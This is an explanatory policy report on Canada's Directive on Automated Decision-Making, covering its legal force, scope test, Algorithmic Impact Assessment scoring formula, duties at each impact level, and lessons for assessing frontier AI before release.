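# Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and its lessons for assessing frontier AI before release

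## What the directive is and where it came from

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for federal departments that use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. The Treasury Board, a committee of the federal cabinet, issued the directive, which took effect on 1 April 2019. The Board's administrative arm, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), writes and maintains the text. The directive's central requirement is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire in which a department describes a system it plans to use, the decisions the system will affect and the precautions around it. The answers determine an impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact), and higher levels require more safeguards. The department must finish and publish the assessment before the system goes live.

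The term "automated decision system" covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, from simple sets of rules to machine learning. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that an authorized official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives as examples deciding whether someone may enter Canada, assessing a benefit application and authorizing a drug for sale. Under the guide, a system is in production once it is in use and affects real clients. This includes a small pilot whose outputs feed into decisions about real people, but not a trial run on sample data.

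### Legal status

The Treasury Board issued the directive under the Financial Administration Act. According to a 2022 slide deck from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, such a directive "sets mandatory requirements for how federal government organizations must operate". But it is not an Act of Parliament or a regulation, and that difference matters a good deal to people outside government.

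*Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026) gathers Canadian legal scholars' definitions of a directive from the 1980s onward and finds that they agree on the essentials. A directive is an internal rule of conduct that an authority issues to steer the officials and bodies under its control. An official who breaks it faces administrative rather than judicial sanctions. A directive gives outsiders no rights or duties. Justice Le Dain of the Federal Court of Appeal similarly wrote in the 1981 case *Maple Lodge Farms* that guidelines that are not regulations lack the force of law and cannot create a right to something that a statute leaves to an official's discretion.

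Directives in general are fairly weak. An authority can usually depart from its own directive when a particular case calls for it, and courts step in when officials apply one so rigidly that they stop exercising judgment. The Treasury Board's directives are stronger because they oblige departments to act and because departments need the Board's approval to fund their operations. As Mabkhout points out, a department that doesn't comply could therefore lose funding. The 2023 text also had a short section on consequences, which let the Board take any measure under the Financial Administration Act it found appropriate. The draft of the next version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), omits that section, and the clause numbering of the text now in force is consistent with its removal.

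If a department refuses someone a benefit with the help of a system for which it never completed an AIA, that person generally cannot go to court to enforce the directive. They can challenge the refusal itself, and a court that reviews it will look for problems such as bad faith, discrimination or unreasonableness, so any judicial control over the directive is indirect. The directive requires departments to tell people how they can contest a decision but adds no new way of doing so, which Mabkhout considers a gap. On her account, the only person likely to answer for non-compliance is the assistant deputy minister in charge, and then only if somebody decides to impose a sanction.

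The directive doesn't cover private companies either, but it does affect those that sell software to departments. When a department uses a proprietary licence, the government must keep the right to access and test the system, for example for an audit or a court case, and to let third parties examine it. Law firms noticed the directive early. Two months after it took effect, Fekete and Ip (2019) explained it to service providers in *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A broader bill for the private sector, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025.

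### Who is responsible for what

Most of the duties fall on the assistant deputy minister whose program uses the system, a senior executive who reports to the deputy head, the department's top civil servant. The deputy head may assign the duties to another official. The assistant deputy minister must ensure that staff complete the AIA, meet the requirements for its impact level, test the system, monitor its results and keep the assessment up to date. Under the 2023 text, a level III system also needs the deputy head's approval before it can operate, and a level IV system needs the Treasury Board's. The 2024 draft kept both rules and added a sign-off by the assistant deputy minister for levels I and II.

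The Chief Information Officer of Canada, who heads an office within the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), issues government-wide guidance and maintains the questionnaire. According to the official instructions, TBS's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the same office oversees departments' compliance and helps them interpret and answer the questions. It may therefore later have to criticize assessments on which it advised departments.

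A department that cannot meet a requirement may seek an exception. The assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must approve the request before it goes to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a government-wide technology committee.

### The life of a system under the directive

A department that wants software to read benefit applications and recommend approval or refusal must consult its lawyers at the concept stage, before building or buying anything. At the start of design, the team fills in a first AIA, and the resulting impact level determines what it has to plan for. From level II upward, for example, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary of it before launch. The team then builds the system, tests the data and the model for bias, and trains the staff who will use it. Shortly before launch,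 it fills in the AIA again, since the finished system may differ from the design. The department approves this final version and publishes it in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. The impact level also determines what the department must tell applicants before and after a decision. After launch, the department monitors the outcomes, publishes information on how well the system is working, and reviews the AIA on a schedule or whenever the system's functions or scope change.

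Clause 6.1.1 of the directive requires departments to complete, approve and publish the final results of the second round of assessment before production. The first round comes from the instructions for the tool, where the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat writes only that departments "should" carry it out. In both rounds, the department answers the questions about its own system, without an outside assessor.

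Departments also had no agreed standard for their systems to meet. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a House of Commons committee that when people began implementing the rules, they looked for acceptable standards, "the bar that they'd need to meet", but nobody had developed any. A department could therefore know which steps to take and still be unsure how good the result had to be.

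### Versions and reviews

The idea goes back to the summer of 2017, when Michael Karlin, an employee of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), published a white paper with seven principles for the government's use of AI and automated decisions. That October he was assigned to write a directive. He and his colleagues worked in the open, with experts from several countries and disciplines. The design settled quickly, as shown by the change log in a French draft, TBS's *Directive sur les processus décisionnels automatisés* (2018). On 4 May 2018 the drafters replaced a planned advisory council with peer review. By 6 June they had added the appendices that scale the requirements to the impact level, and the directive still has both features.

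The directive has changed three times since it took effect:

- 1 April 2019: the first version took effect, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply. The directive applies to systems that they developed or bought after that second date, along with older ones that they have significantly modified since.
- March 2021: a revised text replaced the first. It still covered only services for clients outside government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) also kept an automatic review every six months.
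- 25 April 2023: the amendments from the third review took effect. They extended the directive to internal services such as hiring and the security screening of employees, strengthened the rules on bias testing and explanations, and moved reviews to every two years. New systems had until 25 October 2023 to adjust and existing ones until 25 April 2024.
- June 2025: TBS published the changes from the fourth review, as Macdonald (2025), in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service*, records. An updated questionnaire followed, and the old one stayed available until the end of that year.

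The six-month review cycle would have produced about eight reviews by April 2023, but TBS had finished three. Mabkhout reports the criticism that reviewing the directive every six months kept it under constant revision, which made it harder to manage and left too little time to consult the people it affected. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed the review schedule among the challenges to fix, along with the directive's scope, its provisions for peer review and the timing of the AIA's release. The Chief Information Officer's notice to departments, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), includes a change to address each of these.

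The fourth review was partly about implementing the existing rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), a report on that winter's consultations, groups its seven themes under effective implementation, protection for clients and better impact assessment. The aims included monitoring more closely how departments apply the policy and exempting fewer organizations. Not every proposal was adopted as drafted, so the 2024 draft is an unreliable guide to the final text. For example, the duty to consult lawyers is clause 6.3.10 in the draft and clause 6.3.12 in the final version.

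The June 2025 version is in force, and "the directive" without a year means that version. Mabkhout cites it clause by clause. Departments must now approve the results of an AIA as well as complete one, and must publish the results on the Open Government Portal. Testing before launch must look for factors that could infringe people's rights and freedoms, which replaces the 2023 wording about bias and unfair effects on outcomes. The new version also drops the definition of artificial intelligence, which referred to tasks that ordinarily need "biological brainpower". The Policy on Service and Digital has a definition, with wording taken from the OECD. Mabkhout would have preferred to keep one in the directive itself, but the omission seems to matter little, since the rules cover automated decision systems whether or not they use AI.

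Older copies of the directive still circulate. *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, gives 25 April 2023 as the date of enactment. Copies from that time contain the old definition and some clause numbers that no longer match the current version.

### Why the regime attracts attention abroad

Canada made this kind of assessment compulsory in 2019, early by international standards, and departments must publish the results before they use the system. Other governments can borrow the questionnaire because TBS developed it in public and released it under an open licence. Kaye (2024) traces the designers' repeated changes to the assessment in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a detailed study for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. She names the federal police and the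 departments for employment, transport and veterans among the bodies that had used it.

One of the features that most interests foreign readers is the requirement that departments publish the AIA, and the findings of any peer review, before launch. The directive has clearly required this only since the amendments of April 2023. For the first four years, departments had to complete the AIA before production, but the public might not see it until afterwards. We can therefore learn little from those years about how publication before launch works.

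A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. A pre-deployment assessment is an examination of a system's risks that must be finished before the system is used or released. The AIA is a narrow pre-deployment assessment, because a department completes it for one system and a decision it can describe in advance. But customers will mostly choose what to use a frontier model for after its developer has released it.

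## Which systems must be assessed

A department has to complete an AIA only for a system that the directive covers. Under the scope guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, in the edition dated 24 June 2025, the directive covers a system if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

1. Does the system play a part in an administrative decision?
2. Does it replace or assist human judgment at any point in reaching that decision?
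3. Is it in production?
4. Did the department develop or buy it after 1 April 2020, or significantly modify it after that date?
5. Does the directive bind the institution that uses it?

None of the questions is about whether the system uses AI. Bitar and colleagues, the TBS staff who wrote the third review, explain that the government meant to regulate the automation of one type of decision, whatever technology a department chose. A department may therefore have to assess a few lines of if-then rules but not a very advanced model.

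### How the test works

Administrative decisions include ruling on visas, benefits and drugs, appointing someone to a public service job, and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. They can affect a business, a federal employee or a foreigner who has never been to Canada. Research, program evaluation and drafting documents are outside the directive's scope because they don't directly affect anyone's rights. TBS encourages departments to follow the directive voluntarily for some uses outside its scope, such as systems that support policy decisions. If a department can't tell whether a decision is administrative, TBS tells it to ask its own lawyers.

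The directive covers systems that help an officer make a decision as well as those that make it themselves. A system is covered if it gives the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, or if it settles one step in a series. A department can't avoid the rules just by having an officer review the output and sign the final decision.

The directive does not cover software that leaves nothing to judgment. The guide's examples include a program that calculates costs from published prices and one that limits a benefit to people aged 18 or over because the regulation clearly sets that age. The directive does cover programs that apply rules officials have written from their own experience, such as rules about which applications tend to be complicated, however simple the code. Two programs with similar code can therefore be treated differently, depending on where their rules came from.

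TBS limits the directive to systems in production to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging departments from exploring what the technology can do. But a team that intends to use a system for decisions must plan for compliance while still testing it.

A modification to an older system is significant if it could affect decisions. Examples are upgrading the system's analytical capabilities, applying it to a different group of clients or using it to deliver another service. Security patches and a move to cloud hosting don't count. Retraining a model doesn't count either, unless it significantly affects how the system works, which can be hard to judge.

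The guide's lists of covered and uncovered activities include several pairs with similar technology but different results:

| Use | Covered? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications by age and province under rules set in legislation | No | The rules need no judgment |
| Sorting applications by complexity, with criteria that a machine defined | Yes | The system assists judgment |
| Summarizing an unclassified news article for colleagues with generative AI | No | There is no administrative decision |
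| Summarizing a client's information for an officer who determines eligibility | Yes | The summary informs the decision |
| A chatbot that directs clients to government websites | No | There is no administrative decision |
| A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | Yes | The advice informs the decision |

A department could use the same language model for a news article and a client's file, and only the second use would need an assessment. This distinction is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, because an officer could do both in one morning without the department buying or launching anything. Under the guide, using an existing system to deliver a different service is a significant modification that requires an updated Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), but someone has to notice that the use has changed.

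### Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the federal immigration department, has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to process visa applications faster. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinook condenses complex files into simplified views. The department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, not an AI system, and that it makes no decisions itself.

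Immigration lawyers and advocates object that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information instead of reviewing the full application. They also object to standard refusal templates and to reasons so generic that they seemed to have little to do with the applicant's evidence. According to Das and colleagues, the debate has continued because how officers reach decisions is not transparent. Their account of Chinook is second-hand, since they studied a separate system that sorts visa applications by risk, for which the department has published an AIA.

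Neither of the department's points would put Chinook outside the directive. A spreadsheet can be an automated decision system, and so can a tool that assists a decision without making it. The guide covers tools that present an officer with information from several sources, as well as the summaries of client information in the table above. A visa refusal is an administrative decision, the tool is in live use, and the directive binds the department.

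Chinook's age is a better argument for leaving it out, but it still seems a poor reason to treat it differently from a new tool that does the same job. The department was already using Chinook two years before the April 2020 cut-off, so it needs an AIA only if the department has significantly modified it since then. If the lawyers are right about how officers used it, the risk lies in what the summary omits, and applicants face that risk however old the tool is.

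### Federal employees before 2023

Until April 2023 the directive covered only services for clients outside government. Reevely (2021), in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*, reported on an unpublished draft review, dated 30 March 2021, that his news outlet, The Logic, obtained through an access-to-information request. The internal reviewers warned that leaving out internal uses, such as hiring, promotions, performance reviews and security monitoring in government buildings, could damage public trust in the government's ability to balance innovation and responsibility. They mentioned a press report that the Department of National Defence was turning to two AI services to find job applicants for a diversity campaign.

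Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Reevely that she had seen this as a problem from the beginning. She saw no sense in requiring fairness when the government automates decisions about the public but not about its own people. She also criticized the reviewers for studying the directive's text without looking at how it had worked or how often departments had used it.

In the third review, Bitar and colleagues repeated the warning about public trust almost word for word. They described a campaign to diversify public service executives, in which automated systems used behavioural assessments to shortlist candidates and matched them with vacancies. Staffing decisions can be administrative decisions because of their legal significance, so federal employees could face the same kinds of automated judgment as benefit applicants, but without the directive's safeguards.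 The reviewers doubted that a human decision-maker would always solve the problem, because people tend to treat an algorithm's output as objective.

The directive's wording was also causing trouble. It then applied to systems used to "recommend or make" a decision, and the word "recommend" seemed to exclude tools with a smaller role. TBS had intended to cover any system that could influence the process, even software that only recognizes text in a client's documents.

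According to Reevely, the 2021 draft applied the narrower reading to Clearview AI's face-matching tool, which Canadian police had used. On that reading, the directive would not have covered the tool because the tool itself made no decisions. If the government's own reviewers could read the rule that way, a department could easily do the same. The current guide is clearer, and its covered uses include facial recognition that picks out people for additional scrutiny.

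The amendments of April 2023 dealt with both problems, about two years after the draft. They extended the directive to internal services, and the Government of Canada's notice to departments also lists performance management among these. The reviewers had suggested replacing "recommend" with "support", but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instead referred to making an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client", which covers a score or ranking that an officer uses. The directive still does not cover many internal uses, because they involve no administrative decision. One of Reevely's examples, a model that predicts how much fuel fishery enforcement boats will need, would not require an AIA even now.

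### Who is still excluded

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The largest gap is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes and is exempt under its founding statute. The Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment, is also exempt under its founding statute. The directive binds the civilian Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces it supports, because the Forces don't meet the legal definition of a department. In the 2024 draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat encouraged organizations outside the directive to meet its requirements as good practice.

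National security systems are also excluded, under the broader Policy on Service and Digital. TBS says its direction on them is still evolving. For now, it asks departments that use such systems in administrative decisions to follow as much of the directive as they can, leaving out only requirements that could reasonably be expected to harm national security. A department might test for bias and monitor outcomes but withhold some details from the public. TBS thinks departments can sometimes publish an AIA for these systems, because the questionnaire does not require sensitive information. But all of this is voluntary, and people affected by security decisions may have few other ways to learn about the software used in them.

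The 2023 text also excluded agents of Parliament, the independent offices that report to Parliament rather than to a minister. It named seven, including the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a slide deck for that autumn's consultations, proposed deleting the exclusion to extend the directive's protections to more people.

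TBS very probably adopted the proposal. The first edition of the scope guide gave agents of Parliament as an example of institutions excluded "in full or in part" (Government of Canada, 2024). The June 2025 edition, published in the same month as the amended directive, omits that sentence but keeps the one before it about the Canada Revenue Agency and the Invest in Canada Hub. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current AIA instructions reflect another change from the same review, the duty to approve updated assessments, so at least part of the package took effect.

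### The case for a narrow rule

The directive leaves out most government uses of software, for good reasons. Assessments take staff time, and from level II upward they also require outside experts. If every spam filter and mail-sorting script needed an AIA, departments would spend much of that effort on systems that can't cause anyone to lose a benefit or a job, and readers would have more trouble finding the assessments that matter. TBS also had limited capacity. Bitar and colleagues wrote that the constant reviews of the directive left their team less able to help departments carry it out.

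Limiting the directive to administrative decisions is also sensible, because the law already requires officials to make them fairly and people can already challenge them. The directive extends those standards to decisions that software makes or assists. Because the test doesn't depend on a definition of AI, a department can't avoid assessment by calling its system a spreadsheet instead of AI.

The narrow rule misses harm that doesn't result from a decision about a particular person. Suppose a department uses a model to evaluate a program and then closes it because of a flawed result. Thousands of people might lose a service, but the model would not have needed an AIA because it didn't assess anyone's application. Rules on privacy, security and information management would still apply, but they serve other purposes.

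### Who decides whether the rule applies

Because the directive is narrow, it is important to decide correctly which systems it covers, and the department that wants to use a system makes that decision. Its own lawyers advise on whether a decision is administrative, and its staff judge whether the software assists judgment or whether an update is significant. TBS has a team that answers questions, but a department doesn't need the team's agreement to conclude that the directive doesn't cover a system. Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft requires a department to record that conclusion or publish its reasons.

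Departments have an incentive to find that their systems aren't covered, because coverage brings extra work and public scrutiny. Even officials acting in good faith may settle doubtful cases in the convenient direction, or never ask whether the directive applies. Bitar and colleagues thought many institutions might not have known about the directive or understood which cases it covered.

The fourth review included a proposal for departments to send TBS a summary, before launch, of how each system meets the directive. That would help with systems that departments already accept are covered, but it would not identify the others. A more direct remedy would be for departments to publish a short notice for each system they consider outside the directive, stating which question in the test excludes it. Chinook's notice, for example, might have given its date as the reason, rather than the fact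 that it is a spreadsheet, and critics could then have asked what had changed since 2020.

Without such notices, outsiders can't easily interpret the number of assessments. In 2019–20, Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, documented more than 300 AI projects at various stages of development. By the third review, departments had published only five AIAs. Many of the projects were probably experiments, older systems or tools that affected nobody's rights, but the public couldn't tell them apart from systems that departments should have assessed.

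## How the questionnaire sets a risk level and what each level requires

Once a department accepts that the directive covers its system, its staff fill in the AIA. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, such as what data the system uses and how long its effects on people could last. Another 41 are about mitigation, meaning what the department has done or plans to do to control those risks. The answers earn points, which determine the impact level.

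### The formula

The risk answers produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. In its current instructions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides these points among six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

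The project questions include whether the program attracts lawsuits or intense public scrutiny. The algorithm questions include whether the method is a trade secret and whether it is hard to explain. The only scored question about the decision covers its type, such as immigration, hiring or social assistance. The department answers the impact questions by estimating how reversible the effects are, how long they last and how much the decision could affect people's rights, health and finances. The data questions cover the use of personal information, the data's security classification and who collected the data.

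The mitigation answers produce a separate score of up to 77 points. Four questions about consultation are worth 10 points, and 37 questions about data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are worth the other 67. If a department scores at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, its current score is its raw score minus 15%. Otherwise, its current score is the same as its raw score.

The current score as a percentage of 169 gives the impact level. The official bands are in whole percentages, with nothing about how to treat a score of 50.5%. If the tool rounds in the ordinary way, the bands correspond to these raw scores:

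| Impact level | Band | Raw score, no deduction | Raw score, with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | 0–43 | 0–50 |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | 44–85 | 51–100 |
| III (high) | 51–75% | 86–127 | 101–150 |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | 128–169 | 151–169 |

Suppose a department plans a system that decides benefit applications, and its answers to the risk questions add up to 90 of 169 points. That is 53%, which puts the system at level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls by 13.5 to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II. With 61 or fewer mitigation points, the score stays at 90 and the system remains at level III.

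The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and only if its raw score is 44 to 50, 86 to 100 or 128 to 150. A system with a raw score of 110 will be at level III whatever the department does about mitigation, so the formula gives the department no incentive to do more. A department can get the deduction without any points for consultation, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points and the deduction requires only 62.

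Outsiders can check how many points an answer is worth because the tool's code is public. In the notes to its prototype, the Government of Canada explains that developers put the points in each answer's internal name. In its example, "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none. The notes describe only in general terms how the two scores combine, so the source for the 15% deduction is the official instructions. Published results can also show the points. For example, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which covers the use of machine learning to reduce the work of recalculating employment insurance benefits, lists points next to the answers.

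### Why safeguards don't lower the level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also writes that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change the level. If a department gets level III and then trains its staff and has officers make the final decisions, its system is still at level III. This is sensible, because otherwise the department could use the safeguards to get a lower level and then drop them. The 15% deduction is consistent with this rule because it depends on the mitigation the department reports in the questionnaire, before the level is set.

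But a department can earn some of its deduction by doing things it has to do anyway. The mitigation questions cover whether it has a process for testing its data for bias and a way for clients to challenge decisions, and the directive requires both at every level.

The level can change only when the department completes a new AIA, as it must before launch. At the design stage, many mitigation questions are about plans, such as whether the team *will* have a process for recording when staff override the system. Before launch, the same questions are about what exists. A team that doesn't follow through could therefore lose the deduction in the second round and end up at a higher level than it planned for.

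### Severe effects and moderate scores

The tool adds up points from all six areas, so a severe effect in one area doesn't guarantee a high level. A system that gets the maximum on all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere scores 52 out of 169. That is 31%, or level II, even though the department has said that the effects are irreversible and that the impact on people's rights and health could be very high.

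A real system of this kind would almost certainly get some points elsewhere, such as for using personal information. Still, it would need 34 more points to reach level III and 76 more to reach level IV. The data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions. A system with no data points can score at most 114, or 67%, so it cannot reach level IV however much harm it could do. A system with no impact points could score 117, which is level III.

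This doesn't fit well with the directive's own descriptions of the levels. In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote that level IV decisions often have impacts that are "irreversible and perpetual", but a department could choose those answers and still end up at level II. In the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed changing the descriptions but not the formula. It suggested describing each level partly by the sensitivity of the data and the context of the system, to reflect the areas in the questionnaire more accurately.

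There is a reasonable argument for adding up points. Poor data and an algorithm that nobody can explain make mistakes more likely, so it makes sense for them to raise the level. The method is also easy to follow, and one exaggerated answer won't decide the result. In Kaye's study for the World Privacy Forum (2024), a TBS official explains that more points mean a higher risk level and stricter requirements. But the study warns that scores can create risks of their own when people misread them, especially if a tool comes with too little guidance.

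A minimum level would easily fix the formula's weakness. For example, TBS could put a system at level III or above whenever a department expects a very high impact on rights or health, and use the total score for all other systems. Such a rule might matter even more for a frontier model, because one dangerous capability could outweigh many harmless features.

### When the department doesn't know

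The official instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier version of the page, from 2024, included the same instruction.

A department that isn't sure it has a safeguard gets no credit for it, which is cautious. On risk questions, uncertainty has the opposite effect, because a team that knows less about its system's risks can get a lower raw score. For example, a team that doesn't know how long the effects of a wrong decision could last must choose "brief", the same answer it would give if it had studied the effects and found them to be brief.

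The effect is probably largest at the design stage, when a team knows least. It might plan for level II and discover shortly before launch that the finished system is at level III. By then, the team may have designed the whole process around making decisions without an officer.

The newer questionnaire partly remedies this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes an "unsure" option for whether the training data represent the clients and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. A department that chooses it must explain why it is unsure. The question about the proportion of clients that the system will affect has a similar option. Readers can at least see the uncertainty in these cases. For the other risk questions, telling departments to choose the highest-scoring option until they have an answer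 would be safer and would give them a reason to find out.

### Duties at each level

Some duties, such as consulting lawyers and testing the system, apply at every level. The table shows the main duties that vary by level, based on the 2023 text. Its last column gives the changes that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed in 2024. The version in force since June 2025 may differ from some of these proposals, but under the current instructions, peer review and human involvement still depend on the level.

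| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is available | Same, plus published documentation about the system | Same as III | Notice at level I too; at III and IV, a link to the published explanation replaces the separate documentation |
| Explanation after a decision | Published explanation of common results | Same as I | Individual explanation for anyone refused a benefit or service, or facing regulatory action | Same as III | More detail on the main factors and on how officials used the output |
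| Human role | System may decide alone | Same as I | A person must make the final decision and be able to intervene earlier | Same as III | At lower levels, people check quality and can override the system |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts | No option to publish in a journal instead |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses and proof of completion | Training for every employee who works with the system |
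| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board | Assistant deputy minister at I and II |

The individual explanation must be in plain language. Under the 2024 proposal, a department would have to describe how the system arrived at its output, including the main factors and, where relevant, their weights. It would also have to tell the client how officials used that output. Someone refused a benefit could then check whether the system relied on something false, which they couldn't do with only a general explanation on a website.

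At higher levels, the 2023 text also called for a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for studying how a policy's effects differ by gender, age, disability and other characteristics. The 2024 draft would have required departments to cite the data behind the analysis where possible and to say where data were missing. It also dropped a duty to plan for system failures because the government's security policies already covered it.

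### What it costs to move from level II to level III

A department whose system moves from level II to level III has to publish documentation about the system, send each refused applicant an individual explanation, run training courses and get the deputy head's approval. These tasks take time, but most don't grow with the number of applications, apart from the explanations, which software can draft.

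The requirement that a human make the final decision is likely to add the most work. At level II, a department can let the system approve and refuse applications by itself, but at level III an officer has to decide each one. If a program receives 100,000 applications a year and an officer spends five minutes on each, that comes to about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs. A department that planned to use the system to clear a backlog could lose much of the benefit. The requirement changes little for a system that only gives recommendations to officers, because officers already make the decisions.

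In the example with a raw score of 90, the department could avoid all of this by finding one more mitigation point. The department also fills in the form itself, and the online tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the raw, mitigation and current scores as it does so. The tool keeps answers only on the user's computer, and staff may use it as often as they like. A team could use it to find which design changes would reduce the risk most, or just as easily to find which doubtful answer to change from "no" to "yes". Outsiders would see only the version that the department published.

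Questionable answers are likely because many of the questionnaire's terms are vague. A department gets credit for a "documented process" to test data for bias, but a thorough annual test and a two-page checklist could both count as one. Ashley Casovan said in testimony published on openparliament.ca that agreed standards were missing, and without them it is hard to show that a generous answer is wrong.

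### Whether a human decision-maker helps

The stricter rules at level III depend heavily on the officer who makes the final decision. Bitar and colleagues warned that people tend to see an algorithm's output as objective. An officer with two hundred recommendations to review may therefore accept nearly all of them. The department would then comply with the rule and pay for the officer's time, even though the system was in effect making the decisions.

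The European Union's data protection supervisor notes in a checklist (EDPS, 2026) that the value of human oversight depends heavily on its design and on how an organization carries it out. High-risk systems need more formal and robust oversight, supported by training and technical safeguards. The Canadian requirement, by contrast, is mostly about who makes the decision. The 2023 text doesn't specify how much time an officer should have, or whether the officer should look at the client's file before seeing the recommendation.

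The 2025 questionnaire covers some of this. Departments must state whether staff have been trained on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and whether there is a process for logging overrides. The second question could be especially useful. If officers override one recommendation in twenty, they are probably reading the files, but if they override one in ten thousand, either the system is extremely accurate or nobody is checking it. However, departments have to report only whether they keep a log, not how often overrides happen.

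### A classroom test of the form

Governments have put much more effort into writing impact assessments than into testing them. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) reported one of the few experiments to include the Canadian form. In March 2023 they gave 38 students in a university AI ethics course the Canadian form and two others, one from Microsoft and one from a council of US government chief information officers. The students worked in teams of three or four, each with a machine learning scientist, a product manager and someone to represent users. Each team completed one form during an 80-minute online class.

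All the teams assessed an imaginary generative AI product that could hold realistic video conversations. Half assessed a version that would interview job applicants, and the other half assessed a general-purpose version whose users would choose what kind of person to talk to. The students answered the same questions about the product's risks before and after the exercise.

Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as safety or fairness, was most urgent to protect. Their average level of concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. They also rated machine learning experts as more responsible for dealing with harm, and this rating rose most among those who used the Canadian form. Johnson and Heidari suggest that the form's detailed mitigation section might be the reason. After using the form, one student wanted rigorous logs and an audit trail,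 and another worried about who would lose their job to automation.

The forms seem to have directed the students' attention. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody else did. Several who used the US form became worried about children, who were mentioned only on that form. This is better evidence than the changes in the averages, because no group discussed the product for 80 minutes without a form. Discussion alone might have raised everyone's concern, but it would be less likely to make students worry about the topics on their own form.

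The finding also means that a harm missing from the form may get less attention. One student noticed that the Canadian form had no question about accessibility or about which groups a system might harm most. TBS has since added questions on both.

Several students also couldn't understand how the tool calculated the scores or what they meant. One suggested letting users review a finished draft to see which other answers would lower the score. This would help people trying to avoid level III as much as it would help honest designers. Another student noticed that many mitigation questions were only about whether a procedure existed. An organization could write the procedure itself and put almost anything in it.

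Students with the general-purpose product had more difficulty, and those using the Canadian form were the most likely to mention this difficulty. The form has a section on the decision a system will support, but they had no particular decision to describe. One wrote that the questions seemed meant for someone who both builds a model and applies it in a known area.

The study was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no tests of statistical significance. The students had only a short description of the product and no experience running a public program. Some of their confusion would disappear in a real department with lawyers and program staff. The results show that filling in a form can change what people think about, but they don't show whether the form assigns the right risk level. A useful next experiment would have several departments score the same system separately and compare the levels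 they reach.

### Closed questions and what TBS added

Another criticism is that a completed AIA describes a system's possible effects in detail but includes little about the system itself. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) examined a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The assessment began with yes-or-no questions that left no room to elaborate, including whether the stakes were very high and whether the algorithm would be hard to explain. The questions about training data covered only its general type. Under mitigation, the designers only had to say whether they had documented processes for unexpected impacts.

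A reader of such a form could learn that the stakes were high but not why the tool might make a mistake. Mehta and colleagues concluded that the assessment might work mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". They compared it with model cards, short documents about how well a model performs on particular tests. In their view, model cards give technical details but leave out the wider effects, and impact assessments do the opposite.

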